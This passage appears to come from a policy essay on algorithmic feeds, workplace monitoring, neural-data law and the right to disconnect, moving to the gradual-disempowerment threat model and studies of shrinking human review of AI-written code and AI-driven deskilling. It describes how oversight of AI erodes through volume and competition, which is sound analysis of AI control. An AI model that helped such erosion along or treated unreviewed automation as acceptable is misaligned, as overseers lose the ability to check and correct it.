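Lawmakers were partly worried that the technology doesn't work. A review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry. But inaccuracy is a weak reason for a ban because sensors may improve. Delacroix and Veale's argument would apply more strongly to a system that was always right.

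The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommendation system that doesn't use profiling. Nadia could then see the videos most popular in her country. But she has to find the setting, and the platform may still record what she does. The rule therefore interrupts the loop at the third step but not the first. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop switching Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram back to the profiled feed after they had chosen the one without profiling. Meta said it would appeal. In February 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and personalised recommendations were addictive by design.

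Laws on the right to disconnect protect time after work, but they differ in who has to act. Since 2017, French companies with at least 50 employees have had to negotiate over the right, and an employer that can't reach an agreement writes its own policy. Australian employees may refuse to read or answer messages outside working hours unless the refusal is unreasonable, a right that reached small businesses in August 2025. Portuguese employers must not contact staff during their rest time except in emergencies. The Portuguese rule comes closest to protecting a private space, because an employee who has to refuse a message has already seen it. None of these rules stops employers from using work laptops to measure staff during the day.

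Several places now protect neural data, meaning information from the nervous system. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete data it had collected from a former senator's headset. California has treated neural data as sensitive personal information since January 2025, so consumers can tell businesses to limit some uses of it. Colorado protects neural data only when a company uses it, or intends to, to identify someone.

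| Rule | What it stops | Must the person act? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act's emotion recognition ban | Inferring emotions from biometric data at work and in education | No | Written text, customers, medical and safety uses |
| Digital Services Act | Choosing content by profile | Yes | Collecting the data |
| Australian right to disconnect | Penalising staff who reasonably ignore messages after work | Yes | Monitoring during work |
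| Portuguese duty not to contact | Messages during rest time | No | Monitoring during work |
| California's neural data rule | Some uses beyond what the service needs | Yes | Inferences from other data |

The neural rules depend heavily on the kind of consent that Baruh and Popescu criticise. The Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for such laws, reported in 2024 that 29 of 30 companies selling brain-sensing products to consumers gave themselves almost unlimited access to the data. California's rules also exclude anything a company infers from non-neural information, so they don't cover a business that works out Nadia's mood from her scrolling.

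### What happens when researchers change the feed

Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, ran the largest early test around the 2020 American election and reported it in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023). The test included more than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, some of whom got a chronological feed instead of a ranked one for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Their political attitudes, knowledge and polarisation didn't change measurably.

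Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, but Do They?* (2024) that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking during the experiment, which reduced the amount of untrustworthy news. The comparison was therefore with an unusually careful algorithm. The experiment also lasted three months, which is short compared with years of earlier use.

Researchers later ran experiments without a platform's help. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), gave 1,256 volunteers a browser extension that reordered their feeds on X for ten days during the 2024 American election campaign. Moving hostile and antidemocratic posts down made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and moving those posts up had roughly the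 opposite effect. A language model had to read the posts to reorder them. The experiment supports changing what a feed optimises more than it supports leaving people unmeasured.

*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), by Germain Gauthier and colleagues, comes closest to testing Nadia's example. In 2023 they randomly assigned almost 5,000 active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative in their policy priorities and in their views on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. People who switched the other way showed no comparable change. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those activists after it was turned off.

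The same asymmetry appears in the stylised example, where turning off the app leaves Nadia's preference at 0.86. So an unprofiled feed may protect new users better than people who have spent years with the profiled one. The result comes from one platform in one summer, and neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

Shutting off the internet on phones seems to have broader effects. Noah Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking Mobile Internet on Smartphones Improves Sustained Attention, Mental Health, and Subjective Well-Being*, asked 467 people to block it for two weeks while keeping calls and text messages. About 91% improved on at least one of the measures in the title, and people spent more time exercising and seeing others in person. The volunteers knew what the study was about and many didn't keep the block on throughout,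 so expectations may explain part of the benefit. The experiment also can't show whether people benefited from being free of optimisation or from having fewer distractions.

### How people behave when someone is watching

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid something lawful because they think someone is watching. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) compared visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the American government was monitoring. Visits fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the measure. Changes in the news could account for some of the drop, and it's impossible to tell from page counts who stayed away or why.

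This evidence only partly supports Cohen. Chilling requires people to notice the surveillance, whereas Cohen thinks modulation works because people feel comfortable. Nadia may browse freely on an app that is steadily changing what she likes, and studies of chilling would not detect that change.

Ethan Bernstein's *The Transparency Paradox* (2012) offers better evidence that people need room to experiment. In a mobile-phone factory in southern China, workers hid their own quicker methods whenever managers were nearby, because explaining them was more trouble than following the official procedure. Bernstein put curtains around some production lines, and their output rose by 10% to 15%. The factory still counted finished phones, so organisations can measure results without watching people work.

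Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples of workers in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (2023) and found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, although employers who monitor staff usually expect it to. Monitoring was also associated with slightly more stress. An average across so many jobs can hide cases where monitoring helps, such as safety checks on drivers.

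### Whether the right to disconnect works

The evidence on the right to disconnect is weaker than the evidence on feeds. For *Right to Disconnect* (2023), Eurofound surveyed workers in Belgium, France, Italy and Spain, which all had laws establishing this right. More than 80% still received work messages outside their hours in a typical week. Workers whose companies had a right-to-disconnect policy reported better work-life balance and higher job satisfaction. But companies that adopt a policy may be better employers in other ways, and the survey can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the policy.

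If each employee has to invoke the right to ignore work messages after hours, that right can also unravel, just as a right to refuse scoring can. If most of a team answers at ten in the evening, the one person who doesn't will look uncommitted, even if the law bans penalties. In 2011 Volkswagen agreed with its works council that its servers would stop forwarding email to some German employees' work phones half an hour after their shift ended and start again half an hour before the next one. Nobody had to refuse anything, and no manager could tell who would have answered. A large employer could test such a system by holding back after-hours messages for a random half of its teams and comparing their sleep, stress and output with those of the other teams.

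## How competition, volume and lost skill weaken the safeguards

The housing office could adopt every safeguard described so far, keep them all for five years, and still find them weakened. By then, each reviewer might have twice as many files, with most of the caseworkers who could decide a claim without a score retired, and ministers repeatedly asking why a neighbouring office that dropped human approval pays people faster. Reviewers would still sign every refusal and claimants could still ask for a human decision, but hardly any staff would know how to make one.

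### Institutions that needed people

The broadest version of this worry is gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose influence over their societies in small steps, without any AI system trying to seize power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy.
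2. They also serve people because they need them. A state that depends on taxes and skilled workers has a reason to run schools, and a ruler who depends on soldiers can't push them too far.
3. AI that does the work better or more cheaply removes that need.
4. Organisations that keep people in charge then lose ground to those that don't, and the winners can use their wealth to change laws and opinions.
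5. So people could lose their influence for good, even if each AI system does what its owner asks.

The second step matters most, because it suggests that votes and rights depend on the state's need for its citizens, which no law guarantees. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and still is one, so established institutions can outlast the need that may have helped to create them.

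People on benefits are already close to the position that Kulveit and colleagues fear everyone could end up in, because the office that pays them doesn't need their work. Robodebt shows how badly a government can treat people in that position. But claimants eventually got their money back through a class action, which didn't depend on the government needing them.

Critics think the first step overstates how much influence ordinary citizens had in the past. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions and found that average citizens had almost no independent influence on US government policy once the wishes of the rich and of organised interests were accounted for. Other political scientists replied that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of those questions, and that when the two groups disagreed, the rich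 got their way only slightly more often.

Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want, not that they are just. Their argument can hold even if people have had little influence in the past, because they can still lose the little they have. The criticism applies more strongly to the remedies. Restoring the human participation of twenty years ago would also restore whatever was wrong with it, and institutions that already respond poorly to the public may be slow to notice that they are getting worse.

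*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions a different assumption of gradual scenarios, that technological progress continues uninterrupted while humans increasingly lose power. This assumption needs defending, since a society whose courts, schools and markets were failing might also struggle to keep building better AI.

### Whether a human veto is uncompetitive

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand decisions to AI, perhaps so far behind that they can't compete at all. Whether this is true depends on who pays for mistakes. Let *c* be the cost of reviewing one decision, including the delay, *m* the average number of mistakes that each review prevents, and *k* what a mistake costs the organisation. Review pays for itself if

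*m* × *k* > *c*.

If reviewing each file costs £4 and prevents one mistake per 100 files, it saves the organisation money when a mistake costs the organisation more than £400. A wrongful refusal might cost a tenant £2,000 but the landlord's letting agency only £50. The agency then loses £3.50 on every file it reviews, although each review saves tenants £20 on average. A competitor that skips the review will have lower costs, but only because tenants bear the harm. If the law made agencies compensate tenants for their losses, the agency that reviewed files would have lower costs.

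The claim becomes stronger as software improves. If a review prevents only one mistake in 1,000 files, it saves the organisation money only when a mistake costs more than £4,000. The claim is also stronger where success depends on speed, as in financial trading, and weaker for a mortgage that takes weeks to arrange anyway.

If a law requires every competitor to keep a human veto, keeping one is no longer a disadvantage within that country. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the more value a rule sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it, and that countries compete too. A country that protects human control could become poorer and weaker than one that doesn't. They therefore regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps. Competition between countries is a serious problem for rules about armies or whole economies, but a smaller one for housing benefit, because a British tenant can't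 claim it from an office in another country.

Public offices face a different pressure, from budgets and targets. A minister who counts claims paid per day will see in every report how human review slows payment, but may never see its benefit. Companies set such targets too, and one let researchers measure the effects.

### When output grows faster than review

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the main version. A reviewer can refuse the change, so code review is a veto that thousands of people exercise every day.

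*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, output reached 2.09 times its early-2025 level. AI accounted for only part of that increase. By comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.46. By the end of the study, the company attributed around 90% of pull requests to AI.

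| Measure | Early in the study | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. Of every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, 39 drew a written comment and 11 had no human reviewer. At the later rates and volume, those 100 would become 310. More of them would draw a comment, about 65, but about 99 would have no human reviewer, nine times as many as before.

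The company's target didn't require anyone to give up human review. Reviewers coped by approving more changes without comment, and late in the study the company began letting AI tools approve some changes automatically. A housing office would face a similar choice if its reviewers could check 200 refusals a day and the software started producing 400. It could halve the time spent on each refusal, leave half unchecked, or let the backlog grow by 1,000 files a week, all without changing the rule that a human may overrule any refusal.

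Other studies suggest that the company's experience is fairly common, though they differ on how much of it is due to AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Humans reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did, but the gap disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor. Among the most automated contributors, which the study calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. In projects that stayed active throughout, their rate fell only to about 40%, from roughly 50% before the tools came into use, so their work was already reviewed less than everyone else's.

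*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. People who didn't own the code they were changing got their AI-assisted work approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than even core members did. Without AI, they waited longer than core members. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) is more reassuring. It found that pull requests from four of the five AI agents it studied drew more comments on average than those from humans, which it takes as a sign that reviewers were paying attention. But a comment count can overstate reviewers' attention if it includes automated comments, which made up about half of the total at He's company.

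### What flat merge and revert rates show

As human review shrank, He and colleagues found no sign of the collapse in quality that one might expect if review had been catching serious faults. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%. Reverts, in which developers undo an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of the total. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two.

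The merge rate is very weak evidence of quality, because a reviewer who approves everything also produces a high merge rate. Reverts are better evidence, since they come later, but people can revert only the faults they notice. If 2% of changes are faulty and people notice half of the faults, they revert 1% of changes. If 4% are faulty and people notice only a quarter, they still revert 1%. Reviewers who understand less of the code would plausibly notice fewer faults.

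The flat rates are evidence against a sudden rise in obvious, quickly discovered faults, and He and colleagues claim only that. Their measures leave out security holes, breakdowns and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The rates may also have stayed flat because the old reviews had caught little, or because the AI reviewers were good at the job. The company could distinguish between these explanations by having experienced engineers thoroughly check a random sample of the changes that no human had reviewed.

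A benefits office has even less information about its mistakes, because it seldom learns of a wrongful refusal unless the tenant appeals. A steady rate of successful appeals would therefore be weak evidence that reviewers were still doing their job.

### What happens to skill

Code review also teaches people how a program works, so a team that stops reviewing code may become less able to judge it. The best-known evidence that automation weakens judgement comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen.

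Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

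The study did not assign patients or periods at random, so something besides the use of AI could have changed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against blaming AI alone in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The extra work might have tired the doctors and made them miss more, in which case the study would be evidence about volume rather than skill.

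A later Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Thirteen doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Across 5,013 colonoscopies, the researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
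|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group was significantly worse afterwards. But the trial can't rule out a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a true rate after AI of about 23% to 31%. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and doctors judged polyp size by eye. Everyone also went through the phases in the same order, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss.

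The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. They also cite a three-year study in which doctors who used AI for some patients kept their detection rate without it. The evidence that a few months of using AI makes experienced doctors worse is suggestive but far from conclusive.

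Finding polyps depends partly on knowing where to look, while judging a housing claim depends more on understanding the situation. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested both kinds of skill in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the plane well by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display and recognising instrument failures. If caseworkers are similar, they will lose the ability to spot a suspicious lease long before they forget how to fill in the forms.

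An office can also lose skill through staff turnover, even if no one forgets anything. If a tenth of its caseworkers leave each year and their replacements learn only to check the software's scores, fewer than half the staff will have decided claims on their own after seven years. Kulveit and colleagues add that people stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect machines to take it over, so the decline can begin before the software works well.

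### Keeping people able to take over

A legal minimum of human participation protects it from competitive pressure, because every rival has to bear the same cost. For decades, American and European rules have required at least two pilots on large airliners, although autopilots do most of the flying. Aircraft makers have wanted to let one pilot rest during the cruise, but in 2025 the EU's aviation safety agency concluded that this had not been shown to be as safe as keeping both at the controls. Nobody knows how much of aviation's safety is due to the second pilot, but the rule has survived strong commercial pressure.

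Requiring someone to be present doesn't make them pay attention, as the silent approvals at the software company show. He and his colleagues recommend that organisations set targets for the amount and depth of human review alongside their output targets, and decide in advance which changes can go without review. For the housing office, that could mean limiting the number of files per reviewer and slowing the software down when reviewers reach the limit. Ministers would then see a backlog of files instead of approvals given without proper review.

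Regular practice without AI, the usual remedy for lost skill, may not be enough. The Decoder reports that experts called for it after the Polish study. The doctors in that study did about 34 colonoscopies each without AI in the three months when their detection rate fell. If AI did cause the fall, that much practice did not prevent it. The Norwegian results suggest that longer breaks might work better, but nobody has compared the two approaches.

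Airlines have also tried using practice to preserve skill. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged them to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency couldn't tell how often pilots were doing so. An office that wants to know whether practice works should measure it. For example, a caseworker could decide four claims a week without seeing the software's score. At 40 minutes each, this would take less than three hours, and the office could compare the caseworker's decisions with the software's.

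An institution can recover a lost skill if someone still has it. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in 2006 and started again in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it. This is one more reason for different agencies not to automate the same task in the same way at the same time.

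A manual fallback needs staff and working procedures as well as skill. When ransomware locked the computers of the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro in March 2019, the company refused to pay and ran many of its plants by hand. It kept supplying customers, but the attack cost it tens of millions of dollars. If a housing office that normally decides 400 claims a day lost its software and had only ten caseworkers who could each decide ten a day, it would fall 300 claims behind every day. The office needs a plan for who gets paid first, and it should rehearse that plan by switching the software off for a day each year.

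### Making delegation reversible

An expiry date ends a system's authority unless someone renews it, so the people who want to keep the system have to make the case for it. Legislatures have used such dates for other kinds of delegated power. Texas has reviewed its state agencies this way since 1977, and an agency closes if lawmakers don't renew it. The process has abolished or merged dozens of agencies, but most survive. Congress put an expiry date on the part of the 2001 Patriot Act that the US government later used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and renewed the power several times before Edward Snowden disclosed the collection in 2013. The 2015 deadline gave critics the leverage to end bulk collection, and the power itself lapsed in 2020.

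These cases suggest that an expiry date has little effect by itself but a considerable effect once people have new information. For example, a benefits score could expire every three years unless the benefits office published new tests on refused claims. But the expiry would not be enforced if the office had no other way to pay people, because no minister would let payments stop.

Review bodies need the power to change how a system is used, as well as to criticise it. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined personal data from several agencies to flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. The court found that the 2014 law behind it violated the right to private life. The judgment was effective but slow, coming about six years after the law.

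Amsterdam changed course much sooner. In 2023 it piloted a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, after spending years trying to make the model fair. In live use the model was biased and no better than the caseworkers, so the city dropped it. That was fairly easy because the caseworkers were still there and the pilot had lasted only a few months. After ten years, the city would have had to hire and train a new department first. A body that reviews an automated system each year should therefore also check whether the office could still manage without the system, and refuse to renew it if the office could not.
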